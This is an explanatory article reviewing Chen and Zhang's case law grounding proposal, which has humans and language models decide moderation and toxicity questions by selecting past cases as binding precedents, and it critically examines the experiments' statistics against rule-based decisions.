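# Case Law Grounding: Chen and Zhang's Proposal to Guide Human and AI Decisions by Precedent

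## What is case law grounding, and how does it reach a decision?

Case law grounding (CLG) is a method for deciding questions that depend on a group's norms, such as whether to remove a comment from an online forum. The decision-maker, a person or an AI model, looks at past cases that resemble the new one and marks those that apply to it. The recorded decisions in the marked cases then determine the outcome. Quan Ze Chen and Amy X. Zhang of the University of Washington proposed the method in *Case Law Grounding* (2023) as a complement to written rules, which are the usual way to keep such decisions consistent.

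Chen and Zhang's work exists in three versions: an October 2023 manuscript subtitled "Aligning Judgments of Humans and AI on Socially-Constructed Concepts", a December 2024 manuscript, and the published version, which appeared at the Collective Intelligence Conference in August 2025. They kept the central idea but ran different experiments, so figures from different versions are not interchangeable.

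### The trouble with rules

Chen and Zhang use the word "constitution" for any written set of rules, guidelines or principles for making decisions. Examples include a Reddit community's posting rules and the list of principles a company writes to train a chatbot. Constitutional grounding means deciding a case by consulting such a document. For example, a moderator reads a comment, finds the relevant rules and reaches a verdict.

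Chen and Zhang grant that rules are compact and that simple statements are easy to reason about, but it is hard to choose how detailed to make them. Two forum moderators can both accept the rule "be civil" and still disagree about a sarcastic reply to a newcomer, because the rule doesn't settle that case. The forum could ban sarcasm toward newcomers, then add exceptions for joke threads and for newcomers who started it. Each addition settles more cases but makes the rules harder to use. Chen and Zhang point to Wikipedia, where the vast body of policy pages makes it hard for newcomers to contribute, and to a leaked set of Facebook moderation manuals that ran to over 1,400 pages. People who label data under long instructions may also overlook some of them and make decisions that don't follow them. Writing rules that are both general enough to use and specific enough to be clear takes experts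 and a great deal of work, and Chen and Zhang suspect that it is sometimes impossible.

A decided case conveys a norm by example. If the forum's moderators removed a sarcastic reply last month, the removal shows that they considered that reply uncivil, even though nobody has defined exactly what counts as uncivil. The next moderator can then ask whether a new reply resembles the old one in the ways that matter, which is a narrower question than whether it is civil. People who write guidelines already make some use of this when they attach examples to a rule, but they choose the examples in advance, and a fixed set cannot fit every later comment. CLG retrieves a set of past cases for each new comment.

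Asking "is this like that?" instead of "is this civil?" helps only if people agree more readily about whether cases are alike than about what a rule means, which needs to be tested by experiment. The argument also assumes that past decisions were sound. If a forum's moderators were careless or biased last year, their decisions will be poor precedents this year.

### What the method takes from the courts

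The legal model is the common law, the tradition of England and the United States, in which court decisions form part of the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a precedent as a court decision that has authority over what the law is, and is not just good evidence of it. The doctrine that later courts must stand by such decisions is called *stare decisis*. The common law has a strong form of this doctrine, in which a court must follow a binding precedent even if it believes the earlier court got the law wrong, unless it has the power to overrule. The duty applies only where the facts of the two cases are the same in all relevant respects, and legal theorists have long disputed what makes a respect "relevant".

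A court that cannot overrule a precedent may still distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ. In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee wrongly gives trust property to someone who accepts it in good faith but pays nothing, and a court orders the recipient to return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift to her own disadvantage. The new ruling must keep the factors that the earlier ruling relied on, and it must still support the earlier result.

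Chen and Zhang borrow two features of this system, *stare decisis* and citation. They adopt *stare decisis* on the ground that people see a system as fair when similar cases have similar outcomes. With citation, judges name the cases they rely on, so anyone can trace a decision back through earlier cases and check it. Chen and Zhang simplify the legal process heavily, because courts have trained experts and time to deliberate, while a forum has little of either and far more decisions to make.

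The simplification changes the legal ideas as well as the workload. Where a court would distinguish a precedent, a judge using CLG marks it "doesn't apply", and need not name the difference or show that it leaves the earlier decision intact. CLG also departs from the legal distinction between precedent and analogy. According to the encyclopedia, an earlier decision binds a later court when the cases are the same. When they are merely similar, the earlier decision is an analogy, which the court may find persuasive but is free to reject. CLG makes a decision binding when the circumstances are "substantially similar", which gives analogies the force that courts reserve for precedents. Much therefore depends on which cases the judge marks.

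### From archive to verdict in three steps

Retrieval comes first. A language model turns the text of every case into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together. Software then compares the new case with each past case by cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v* this is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The software returns the *k* nearest past cases, and *k* is the size of the retrieval window.

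A lawyer would search by jurisdiction, statute or type of evidence, using indexes built by specialists. Forums have no such index, so Chen and Zhang treat textual similarity as a reasonable proxy for relevance, though they acknowledge its weakness. Two comments may score as similar because both mention the same town, even when the town has no bearing on the decision, and a relevant case may score lower because its incidental details differ. The 2023 manuscript sketches some remedies, such as letting the judge rate which facts matter or compare cases on a single chosen aspect. The experiments used a simpler prototype, which compared cases using a general-purpose OpenAI embedding and cosine similarity.

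In the second step, the judge marks each retrieved case as "precedent" or "doesn't apply." "Precedent" means that the circumstances are substantially similar, so the old case supports a similar decision in the new one. "Doesn't apply" means that the cases differ in some critical respect, so the argument for the old decision does not carry over. This second mark does not imply the opposite verdict, so a case that receives it counts for neither side. In Chen and Zhang's example, one case involves a minor and the other an adult. That difference may prevent the argument from carrying over, but both cases may still end the same way.

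In CLG, the judge says whether a case is a good precedent but does not explain why. Earlier work had found that full written arguments help crowds of online workers with hard judgments, but they take a lot of labour to write.

In the third step, the most common decision among the marked precedents becomes the decision in the new case. The 2023 manuscript describes this as taking the majority. Chen and Zhang later added a rule that a tie goes to the tied decision whose marked case is closest to the new one. If the judge marks nothing, all the retrieved cases tie at zero votes, so the decision in the closest one is used. A court would reason further when precedents conflict, but CLG gives each marked case one vote, regardless of its age or how much thought went into it.

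The precedents are binding in the sense that the judge must follow the result of the count. Chen and Zhang compared this with a non-binding arrangement in which people saw the same past cases but could decide as they liked.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a baking forum has to decide on a new comment: "I make these loaf tins myself, message me if you want to buy one." The software returns five past comments from the forum's archive.

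| Case | Past comment | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A member offers to lend out a loaf tin | 0.10 | keep |
| 2 | A potter advertises baking dishes | 0.14 | remove |
| 3 | A member promotes a paid bread course | 0.18 | remove |
| 4 | A member asks which tin suits a recipe | 0.21 | keep |
| 5 | A member, when asked, says that they sell sourdough starter | 0.25 | keep |

Counting all five cases gives a vote of three to two for keeping the comment. This is a nearest-neighbour vote, a standard machine learning technique that needs no judge. Chen and Zhang expect it to work well in the easy regions, where similar comments nearly always received the same decision, and to fail in the harder ones. It is the natural baseline for CLG because any effect the judge has must appear as a difference between the vote of all the retrieved cases and the vote of the selected ones.

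A judge who thinks selling is the relevant feature would mark cases 2, 3 and 5, giving a two-to-one vote for removal and reversing the outcome. Another judge might think the relevant feature is an offer of kitchenware to other members, and mark cases 1 and 2. That gives one vote each way, and the comment stays because case 1 is closer, at 0.10 against 0.14 for case 2. A third judge might find no case comparable and mark none. The outcome then follows the closest of the five, case 1, and the comment stays.

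A judge can select from five cases in 32 ways, including selecting none. Of these selections, 21 end in "keep" and 11 in "remove". The precedents therefore bind the judge rather loosely. If the window holds cases decided both ways, the judge can reach either verdict by marking the right cases. If all the retrieved cases ended the same way, the judge cannot reach a different verdict, even if sure that the new comment is an exception. Widening the window makes it more likely that the correct decision is available, but it also gives the judge more freedom.

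### Precedents without reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common law judgment typically contains the facts, the legal question, the court's reasoning, its ruling and the result. A CLG precedent needs only the facts and the result. Later courts use the missing parts to work out which other cases a decision covers. In a well-known case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that had a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable. The decision could apply to beverages, to anything people consume, to articles for human use, or to anything that can cause injury if made negligently. The facts and the result fit all of these readings, and lawyers choose among them mainly by reading the court's reasons.

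The baking forum has the same problem on a small scale. The archive shows that the moderators removed the potter's advertisement, but not whether they objected to selling, to advertising by an outsider, or to a comment unrelated to the thread. The judges in the example marked different cases because each assumed a different reason for the removal, and the record cannot show which of them read the old decision correctly.

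In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), legal scholar Nicholas Caputo makes a similar objection to a related proposal from the same university, which would guide AI models with a collection of prepared scenarios. Following the jurist Cass Sunstein, he observes that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, so a method built on cases has to settle which similarities matter. Legal opinions do this by explaining why the law treats some things as alike and others as different. Caputo, who began collaborating with the Washington researchers after writing the article, complains that their proposal leaves the choice of relevant features to experts. CLG instead leaves it to each judge, who decides alone in each case and doesn't state which features mattered, so the objection applies more strongly to CLG.

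### Can a judge choose the verdict first?

Chen and Zhang's definition of a precedent raises another difficulty. They say precedents are cases that "fall on the same side of the decision bound" as the case under judgment, but a judge who knows which side the new case falls on already knows the verdict, which the procedure is supposed to deliver. The judge can also see the past decisions while selecting precedents, so in a task with two possible outcomes, they may just pick the cases that had the outcome they want.

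A judge who works in that order can justify either verdict. Someone who has already decided to remove the comment marks cases 2 and 3, and the count is two to nothing for removal. Someone who wants to keep it marks cases 1, 4 and 5, and the count is three to nothing for keeping it. Both records look sound because the marked precedents are unanimous, but each count only reflects the opinion the judge started with. Only a window with no cases on the judge's preferred side would prevent this.

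The definition does not require judges to work backwards from a verdict. Its other half concerns similar circumstances, which a person can assess without a verdict in mind, and the note that inapplicable cases need not have opposite outcomes also supports this reading. The 2023 experiment provides some indirect evidence that people did more than work backwards. After reviewing the cases, participants also entered a free verdict, and these verdicts differed in accuracy from the ones derived from their selections. If everyone had picked cases to match a settled opinion, the two would almost always have agreed. Some judges may still have worked backwards some of the time. Hiding the past decisions until the selection is complete would remove the easiest way to do so.

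Human courts face the same suspicion. Caputo notes the familiar charge that judges merely present their policy preferences as law. But a court has to defend its choice of precedents in writing, and critics can attack that defence, whereas critics of a CLG decision have only the list of cases.

Chen and Zhang argue that the list is valuable because it helps someone who objects to a decision say which part went wrong. People select the precedents, and a fixed procedure derives the verdict from them. Someone whose comment was removed might argue that the marked cases do not resemble theirs, and the community can then discuss that comparison instead of the whole verdict. Or they might accept the comparison but dispute the old decisions, and the community can then look at how those were made, whether by a vote, by deliberation or by citing older cases. What should happen to a precedent that the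 community no longer supports is a separate problem. Chen and Zhang think a decision that cites a rule is harder to challenge, because it can be unclear how several rules combined to produce it, or whether a rule that nobody cited would have changed it.

CLG has a clear advantage on that last point because the record includes the cases that the judge saw and rejected. In the baking example, anyone can see that the judge who marked cases 2, 3 and 5 passed over the closest match, the loan of a loaf tin. An objector can ask why, but the procedure does not require the judge to have an answer, and an appeal would have to gather the reasons that the original decision left out.

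Auditing the selection also requires some shared idea of what a good selection looks like, and the figures in the 2023 manuscript are discouraging. Chen and Zhang measured participants' agreement on which precedents applied using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when several judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The median was −0.042 for judgments about who was at fault in personal conflicts and −0.067 for comment moderation, both slightly worse than chance. Agreement on which written rules applied was even lower, at −0.128 and −0.097. Chen and Zhang offer explanations that may account for part of this, including that each participant set their own threshold for calling a rule "applicable" and that more separate judgments leave more room to differ. But if five people looking at the same past cases cannot agree on which ones apply, a reviewer who finds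 a selection odd has little basis for calling it wrong.

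## Do people decide more accurately and consistently with precedents than with rules?

In Chen and Zhang's first comparison of precedents with rules, workers disagreed about which past cases applied. The verdicts derived from their selections still matched the community's recorded decisions more often than the verdicts of people working from rules, and they also matched one another more often. In a second experiment, reported in the published version, precedents did better than rules in all five groups, though the difference in one group was small enough to be chance.

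### The 2023 experiment

Chen and Zhang recruited 156 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, workers read posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The workers decided whether the poster was at fault. In the other task, they decided whether a comment posted in a Reddit community should be removed.

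Each task had 48 cases, split into eight sets of six. Five workers judged each set with written rules, and five others judged it with precedents. The rules group saw the community's guidelines, ticked the ones that informed their decision and gave a verdict. The precedent group used CLG, so the precedents each worker marked determined that worker's verdict.

Accuracy in both tasks means agreement with the ground truth, which is the decision recorded for the community. For the conflicts, this was the verdict r/AmItheAsshole users reached by voting. Chen and Zhang used only posts with a clear verdict of fault or no fault and cut long posts to ten sentences, so some workers judged a shorter story than the voters had read.

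The comments came from NormVio, a dataset that Park and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021). It contains 52,012 Reddit comments, of which moderators had removed 20,137. According to *CPL-NoViD* (2023), a later study of the same data, each removed comment is matched with up to two from the same post that moderators had not removed. "Keep" is a weaker label than "remove" because a removal records a moderator's decision, while a comment may stay up because no moderator read it. A worker who would remove such a comment is marked wrong, even if the moderators would have agreed.

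Chen and Zhang also chose hard cases on purpose. The nearest-neighbour vote was right on no more than half of these cases in each task. They feared that easy cases would dominate a random sample and hide the difficult ones.

| 2023 manuscript | Conflict verdicts | Comment moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with rules | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy with binding precedents | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| *p*-value for that difference | 0.063 | 0.027 |
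| Accuracy with non-binding precedents | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| Median kappa with rules | −0.132 | −0.105 |
| Median kappa with binding precedents | 0.131 | 0.328 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equally accurate. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the gain in moderation is statistically significant and the gain on conflicts is not. In every condition, forty workers judged six cases each, for a total of 240 verdicts per condition. Precedents therefore produced 23 more correct verdicts than rules on conflicts and 26 more in moderation.

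People who used rules did about as well as chance. People who used precedents did better, but were still wrong about two times in five. That accuracy is modest for a working moderation system. However, the cases were picked for their difficulty, so we can't infer much from it about how either group would handle typical comments.

The selection of cases also complicates the comparison with the nearest-neighbour vote. Chen and Zhang chose the cases because the vote did badly on them, and they counted its ties as errors. Someone who marked precedents at random would break some of those ties correctly, and so could score above the vote without any insight into the cases. This makes it harder to interpret their observation that workers with precedents beat the vote's 50% while workers with rules only equalled it. The comparison between precedents and rules does not have this problem, because both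 groups of workers faced the same cases and neither group's answers influenced which cases were chosen.

### How much agreement comes from the shared list?

Median kappa rose from below 0, the level expected by chance, to 0.131 on conflicts and 0.328 on moderation, even though the workers agreed no better than chance about which cases were precedents.

The procedure itself can produce this pattern. All five workers saw the same retrieved cases, and a majority count turned their marks into verdicts. Suppose the list holds five cases, four of which ended in "keep", and the workers mark cases by tossing coins. Of the 32 possible selections, at least 26 lead to "keep", however ties are settled. Even if the other six all lead to "remove", the chance that two workers reach the same verdict is

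(26/32)² + (6/32)² ≈ 0.695.

Now suppose half the lists in the experiment lean toward "keep" in this way and half lean toward "remove". Both verdicts are then equally common overall, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is

(0.695 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.39.

That is higher than either figure in the experiment, even though the workers in this calculation paid no attention to the cases. Their lists are invented, and the real workers probably did better than toss coins, since they were more accurate than the rules group. But the calculation shows that the rise in kappa does not require any shared understanding of the community's norms. A nearest-neighbour vote over a fixed list would also give the same verdict on a case every time, whether or not that verdict was correct.

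Chen and Zhang also found that the free verdicts, which workers entered after marking the cases, agreed with one another much less than the derived verdicts did. The same people had read the same cases, so most of the extra consistency came from the count. Chen and Zhang regard this as the purpose of binding precedents, which leave less room for a person's own views. Someone whose comment is up for removal may be better off if the outcome depends less on which moderator is on duty, as long as the list points to the right decision.

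### A second experiment with members of the groups

Mechanical Turk workers may know nothing about the communities whose norms they apply, so for the published experiment Chen and Zhang looked for people closer to the groups that had made the original decisions. They recruited 35 Reddit users by advertising in r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, and gave each user comments from a community they frequented. The r/AmItheAsshole task was therefore to moderate comments, and its results cannot be compared with the 2023 figures for verdicts on posters. The comments again came from NormVio, and the rules were each community's published guidelines. The participants were ordinary members, but the ground truth was based on moderators' decisions.

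Another 60 people, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. The posts and original ratings came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had been harassed were more likely to call a comment toxic. Chen and Zhang grouped raters by whether they had often seen toxic posts and whether such posts had targeted them personally. They recruited people who had seen toxic posts without being targeted and people who had experienced both, but found no participants who had experienced neither. The ground truth for each group came from the original raters with the same history. Those raters had worked through Mechanical Turk, which Chen and Zhang now avoided because of recent concerns about the quality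 of work there. These concerns are also relevant to their own 2023 results, because careless workers would help explain why verdicts made with rules were no better than chance.

Chen and Zhang again chose cases meant to be difficult. For toxicity, they picked posts where the groups disagreed with each other but the members of each group mostly agreed. Such posts suit CLG well because an archive of one group's ratings shows where that group differs from the others. For moderation, they chose large communities with a balanced mix of kept and removed comments. They used half of each sample as precedents and divided the other half into batches of ten to be judged.

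For each new case, participants in the precedent condition saw the 15 nearest past cases and the group's decisions on them, while those in the rules condition saw no past decisions. The published gains appear below beside the accuracies from an intermediate draft of the paper. The draft gives the same numbers of participants but slightly different gains for toxicity.

| Group | Rules (draft) | Binding precedents (draft) | Gain in points (draft) | Gain in points (published) |
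|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, not targeted | 56.0% | 72.1% | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 29.3% | 49.0% | 19.7 | 19.1 |
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7% | 90.0% | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| r/Games | 73.3% | 89.3% | 16.0 | 16.0 |

All of the five gains except the one for r/AmItheAsshole were statistically significant at 0.05. The toxicity percentages look low beside the others because a rating had to match the correct level out of five, so a random guess would be right one time in five.

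In the intermediate draft, agreement also rose in all three communities when members used precedents instead of rules. Kappa went from 0.139 to 0.737 in r/Games, from 0.07 to 0.489 in r/Coronavirus, and from 0.346 to 0.605 in r/AmItheAsshole. Consistency should not be taken as a sign of accuracy, however, because precedents made members of r/AmItheAsshole agree with each other far more often but hardly improved their accuracy. Precedents had no consistent effect on agreement about toxicity. Chen and Zhang suggest that this is because members of a community share norms and context, whereas people who merely gave the same answers to a survey do not. The five-point scale may also have played a part, since ratings from 1 to 5 can vary more than choices between "keep" and "remove".

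### Does anyone need to select the precedents?

The comparison with rules cannot show whether the gain comes from the past decisions themselves or from a person choosing among them. In the intermediate draft, Chen and Zhang compared people's selections with a nearest-neighbour vote, which counts the outcomes of the same retrieved cases, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. For most groups, the vote alone was already a strong method.

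This weakens the argument for the human step but does not show that the step is useless, since samples this small could easily miss a modest benefit. Chen and Zhang also simulated smaller retrieval windows by discarding every mark outside the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 10 cases. The vote's accuracy dipped at three cases in r/Coronavirus and at ten in r/Games. People's selections were less affected at those points, probably because people had rejected misleading cases. These dips were rare, and Chen and Zhang conclude that improving the stock of precedents could help more than the selection step does.

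The same simulation showed a difference between the toxicity groups. For people who had been targeted, accuracy fell whenever the window grew beyond the single nearest case, with or without human selection. The posts and retrieved cases were the same for both groups, and only the recorded ratings differed. Chen and Zhang infer that the targeted group's judgments depend more on the details of each post, so ratings of less similar posts are a poorer guide. A community adopting CLG could not assume that the same window will work for every group.

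### Binding and non-binding precedents

In both experiments, Chen and Zhang tested whether it matters if people must follow the count of past decisions. They compared the verdicts derived from the count with the decisions the same participants made freely.

In 2023, people shown precedents were less accurate when they were free to decide than when the precedents were binding. Their accuracy was 53.7% compared with 59.2% on conflicts, and 47.9% compared with 61.7% on moderation. On moderation, people who were free to decide were also slightly less accurate than the rules group. Chen and Zhang concluded that showing people relevant examples is not enough, and that the verdict has to follow from the precedents.

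The second experiment makes that conclusion hard to generalise. In the intermediate draft, free decisions in r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole could be as accurate as binding ones, depending on the size of the window, and were generally more accurate than decisions made with rules. In r/Coronavirus and both toxicity groups, free decisions were often about as accurate as those made with rules, or less accurate.

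In the published version, the order is reversed in r/AmItheAsshole. Members who saw the precedents and then decided freely were 20.0 points more accurate than those using rules. Binding the same members to their own selections reduced that gain to 3.3 points.

Chen and Zhang have offered two explanations for this exception. Before publication, they attributed it to long and complex cases. Long comments contain more of the incidental detail that can cause poor retrieval. But poor retrieval alone would not explain why people who read the retrieved cases before deciding for themselves did so well. The retrieval errors would have to distort a count of the cases without misleading a person who reads them. For instance, a reader might learn from several loosely related cases what the moderators tolerate, even when no single case is close enough to serve as a precedent.

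In the published version, they point instead to the community's permissiveness. Members of a tolerant forum might correctly sense that a rude comment can stay even though similar ones were removed, and they can act on that sense when they are free to decide. But members in the rules condition were equally free to act on it, and they were 20 points less accurate. A general leaning toward "keep" wouldn't help much on a balanced sample either, because it would raise accuracy on the comments that stayed up and lower it on those that moderators removed. Tolerance could still be part of the answer if the written guidelines made members stricter than the moderators were, and the past cases corrected this.

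The participants' existing answers could help decide between the two explanations. If length is to blame, the binding verdicts should be wrong most often on the longest comments. If permissiveness is to blame, most of the errors should be comments that the count removed but the moderators had left up.

### Small samples and several tests

The largest gain in the second experiment, 23.3 points on r/Coronavirus, comes from the least data. Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per condition for each batch of ten cases, and obtained three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. If three people per condition finished the r/Coronavirus batch, each condition produced 30 verdicts. The reported accuracies of 90.0% and 66.7% then correspond to 27 and 20 correct answers, a difference of seven verdicts on ten comments. One unusually careful or careless person in a group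 of three could account for much of the gain.

A significance test does not fully protect against this. The test was paired, and because different people worked in the two conditions, the natural pairing is by comment. That accounts for some comments being harder than others, but not for the possibility that three other members of r/Coronavirus would have judged the same ten comments differently.

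Running several tests also raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one is about 23% when no real differences exist. Chen and Zhang report no correction for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. The *p*-values for the four significant groups were 0.010, 0.019, 0.045 and 0.029. By this calculation, which is not Chen and Zhang's own, the first is right at the new threshold and the other three are above it. The same correction for the two tests of 2023 gives a threshold of 0.025, and the moderation result, at 0.027, is slightly above it.

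Bonferroni's correction is strict because it guards against even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The third smallest, 0.029, is below its threshold of 0.03, so it and the two smaller values count as significant. The fourth, 0.045, is above its threshold of 0.04. Three of the four gains therefore remain significant.

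The overall direction of the results is more certain than any single result. Binding precedents beat rules in both tasks in 2023 and in all five groups later, with different participants and mostly different material. The two toxicity groups rated the same posts, so the seven results are not all independent, but chance alone would seldom produce such a consistent pattern. It is reasonable to believe that people given a group's past decisions will usually match its later ones better than people given its rules. The size of the improvement in a particular community is far less certain, and the r/AmItheAsshole result suggests it may be very small.

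## Do language models judge better with precedents than with rules?

In Chen and Zhang's published experiment, using precedents instead of rules raised the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by more than it raised people's accuracy in all five groups. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had shown similar gains in 2023. Both models are now several generations out of date. The comparison also favoured precedents, because the model saw the group's past decisions only in the precedent condition.

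### Two ways to prompt a model

In 2023, GPT-3.5 was given a single prompt containing a description of the task, one or two worked examples, the new case, and a list of similar past cases with their decisions. Following the pattern of the worked examples, it compared the past cases with the new one, labeled each one as a precedent or not, counted the outcomes and wrote a final decision. The rules prompt had the same layout. The model wrote whether each rule applied, counted those that did and gave a decision.

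No software checked that the final decision followed from the count. GPT-3.5 could miscount or give a verdict that its chosen precedents did not support, so the precedents were not strictly binding. But the worked examples pushed the model toward following them, because each accepted precedent came with a statement that the new case would probably end the same way.

In the published version, Chen and Zhang no longer had the model count the decisions in past cases. They showed GPT-4 Turbo one past case at a time, with its decision, and asked whether it was relevant to the new one. With 15 retrieved cases, the model answered 15 separate questions, with no record of its earlier answers. A fixed rule then counted the decisions in the relevant cases, as it did for people. In the rules condition, the model received all the guidelines in one prompt and gave the verdict itself.

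The new prompt also loosened the test for relevance. A past decision counts if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, whereas the 2023 definition of a precedent required substantially similar circumstances. Since the software has already picked the past cases for their similarity, nearly all of them could pass. In the baking forum, all five retrieved comments have something in common with an offer to sell loaf tins. A model that took the instruction literally would accept all five and reproduce the nearest-neighbour vote, three to two for keeping the comment. GPT-4 Turbo added less to the vote the more often it did this.

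### GPT-3.5 on the hard cases

GPT-3.5 judged the same 48 conflicts and 48 comments as the Mechanical Turk workers. On conflicts, it matched the recorded verdict 30 times with rules (62.5%) and 42 times with precedents (87.5%). On moderation, it was right 34 times with rules (70.8%) and 45 times with precedents (93.8%). Chen and Zhang ran the model once per case and reported no significance test. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives a *p*-value below 0.01 for each task, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

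This is the only experiment in which Chen and Zhang quantify a model's advantage over the nearest-neighbour vote, but they chose the cases because the vote did badly on them.

GPT-3.5's training may explain part of its success. The posts and comments were public on Reddit before its training data ended, and Chen and Zhang suspect that it had learned from these communities, though they do not expect it to have seen the decisions themselves. That is less certain for the conflicts, because members of r/AmItheAsshole post their verdicts as replies to the story, and a model trained on the whole thread could have read both. But such exposure would help with rules as well as with precedents, so it explains the high scores better than it explains the gap between the two methods.

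Chen and Zhang then replaced the fixed worked examples with ones based on the rules or precedents that human workers had most often marked. Over five runs, accuracy with precedents stayed about the same or rose slightly, while accuracy with rules fell. Chen and Zhang suggest that "this rule applies" may mean something different for people than for models. Another possible explanation is that the workers' choices of rules made poor examples, since the workers had agreed about which rules applied less often than chance would predict.

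### GPT-4 Turbo in five groups

The table compares the model's gains with the human gains, in percentage points. The last column comes from a larger run that appears only in the intermediate draft.

| Group | People (published) | GPT-4 Turbo (published) | *p*-value for GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, larger run (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 | 0.004 | 20.7 or 24.8 |
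| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 | 0.006 | unclear |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 | 0.011 | 9.2 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 | 0.229 | 13.3 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 | 0.006 | 30.0 |

Four of the five published gains are statistically significant, and they remain so after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The exception is again r/AmItheAsshole. Its gain of 13.3 points was significant (*p* = 0.0047) in the larger run, which used cases that people had not judged, so the main experiment may have had too few cases to detect it. The gain in r/Coronavirus fell to 9.2 points in the larger run and was only just significant.

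The draft's account of the larger run contains a mistake. It reports significant gains in six groups but lists only five figures, and it labels both 20.7 and 24.8 as the gain for people who had seen toxic posts without being targeted. One of the two presumably belongs to another toxicity group.

r/Games has the largest gain in both runs, partly because the model did so badly with that community's rules. Members of r/Games handled the rules much better than GPT-4 Turbo did. The community had 27 rules with detailed descriptions, while r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole had about ten each. Chen and Zhang suspect that the long list made it harder for the model to apply the right criteria, whereas members could grasp many of the rules intuitively. The prompts may have made this worse, since the model assessed past cases one at a time but had to weigh all 27 rules in a single answer. Asking about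 each rule separately would show how much of the 32.9-point gain is due to the length of the list.

With precedents, people and the model were about equally accurate overall. The model did slightly better in r/AmItheAsshole, often on comments whose retrieved cases were long and complex. Chen and Zhang suggest that people may have tired of reading 15 such cases.

### How many past cases does the model need?

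Chen and Zhang tested smaller retrieval windows by discarding the model's marks on the more distant cases, as they had done with people's marks. This works well for GPT-4 Turbo because it marked each case in answer to a separate question, so the other 14 cases could not affect the mark. People saw the cases together, so a shorter list might have changed their marks.

The results appear beside two reference lines, the nearest-neighbour vote and the best possible score, called the oracle. The oracle counts a decision as correct whenever at least one case in the window has the right outcome, because a perfect judge could mark only that case.

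With a window of one case, the model, the vote and the oracle must all score the same, because that case decides the outcome whether or not the model accepts it. If the model rejects it, the rule for an empty selection is to use the closest case, which is the same one.

The model's choices matter only in larger windows, and there the oracle soon becomes too generous to be useful. Suppose each retrieved case has only a 20% chance of carrying the right outcome, independently of the others. The chance that none of 15 cases carries it is

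0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035,

so the oracle would still be right more than 96% of the time. The vote is a better yardstick, but Chen and Zhang report significance tests of the model only against rules. Their tests therefore don't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo was a good judge of precedents or just an expensive way to count neighbours.

Chen and Zhang favour larger windows in their abstract, but their results only weakly support this. They found no consistent relation between window size and accuracy, for people or for the model, and no significant difference between neighbouring sizes. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for people who had seen toxic posts without being targeted and at about five in r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at ten in r/Games. Windows of one or three cases gave erratic results, so the evidence better supports avoiding very small windows than preferring larger ones in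 general.

Chen and Zhang also warn that a community could not test window sizes in practice, because new comments have no recorded decision to check against. But a community could test them on old comments by hiding some of its past decisions, predicting them from the rest, and choosing the window size that predicts them best.

### The rules condition had less information

The main objection to these experiments is that the two conditions gave the model different amounts of information. The model saw past decisions from the same source as the answers when it was given precedents, but not when it was given rules, except for the worked examples in 2023. Chen and Zhang note that moderators often apply criteria that their guidelines leave out. A model that reads only the guidelines cannot learn those criteria, so one would expect past decisions to help.

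Rules were probably at the greatest disadvantage for toxicity. The rules prompt lists signs that content is "commonly toxic" and has the model give a rating from 1 to 5, but does not specify whose rating to predict. The groups disagreed on these posts, yet unless the list differed between groups, the model had no basis for rating a post differently for each. It also could not learn how a group used the scale, such as whether a crude joke usually gets a 2 or a 3. Past ratings show both how the groups differ and how each uses the scale.

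A community choosing between its guidelines and its archive of past decisions may not mind this imbalance, because it has good reason to use the archive if that leads to better decisions. But comparing CLG with rules cannot show that CLG is the best way to use the archive. That requires comparing CLG with other methods that have access to the same decisions.

An alternative to CLG is to put both rules and examples in the prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach for content moderation, with the policy text followed by examples of content that does and does not violate it. If such a prompt performed as well as CLG, CLG's benefit would come from seeing decisions, and the binding count would be unnecessary.

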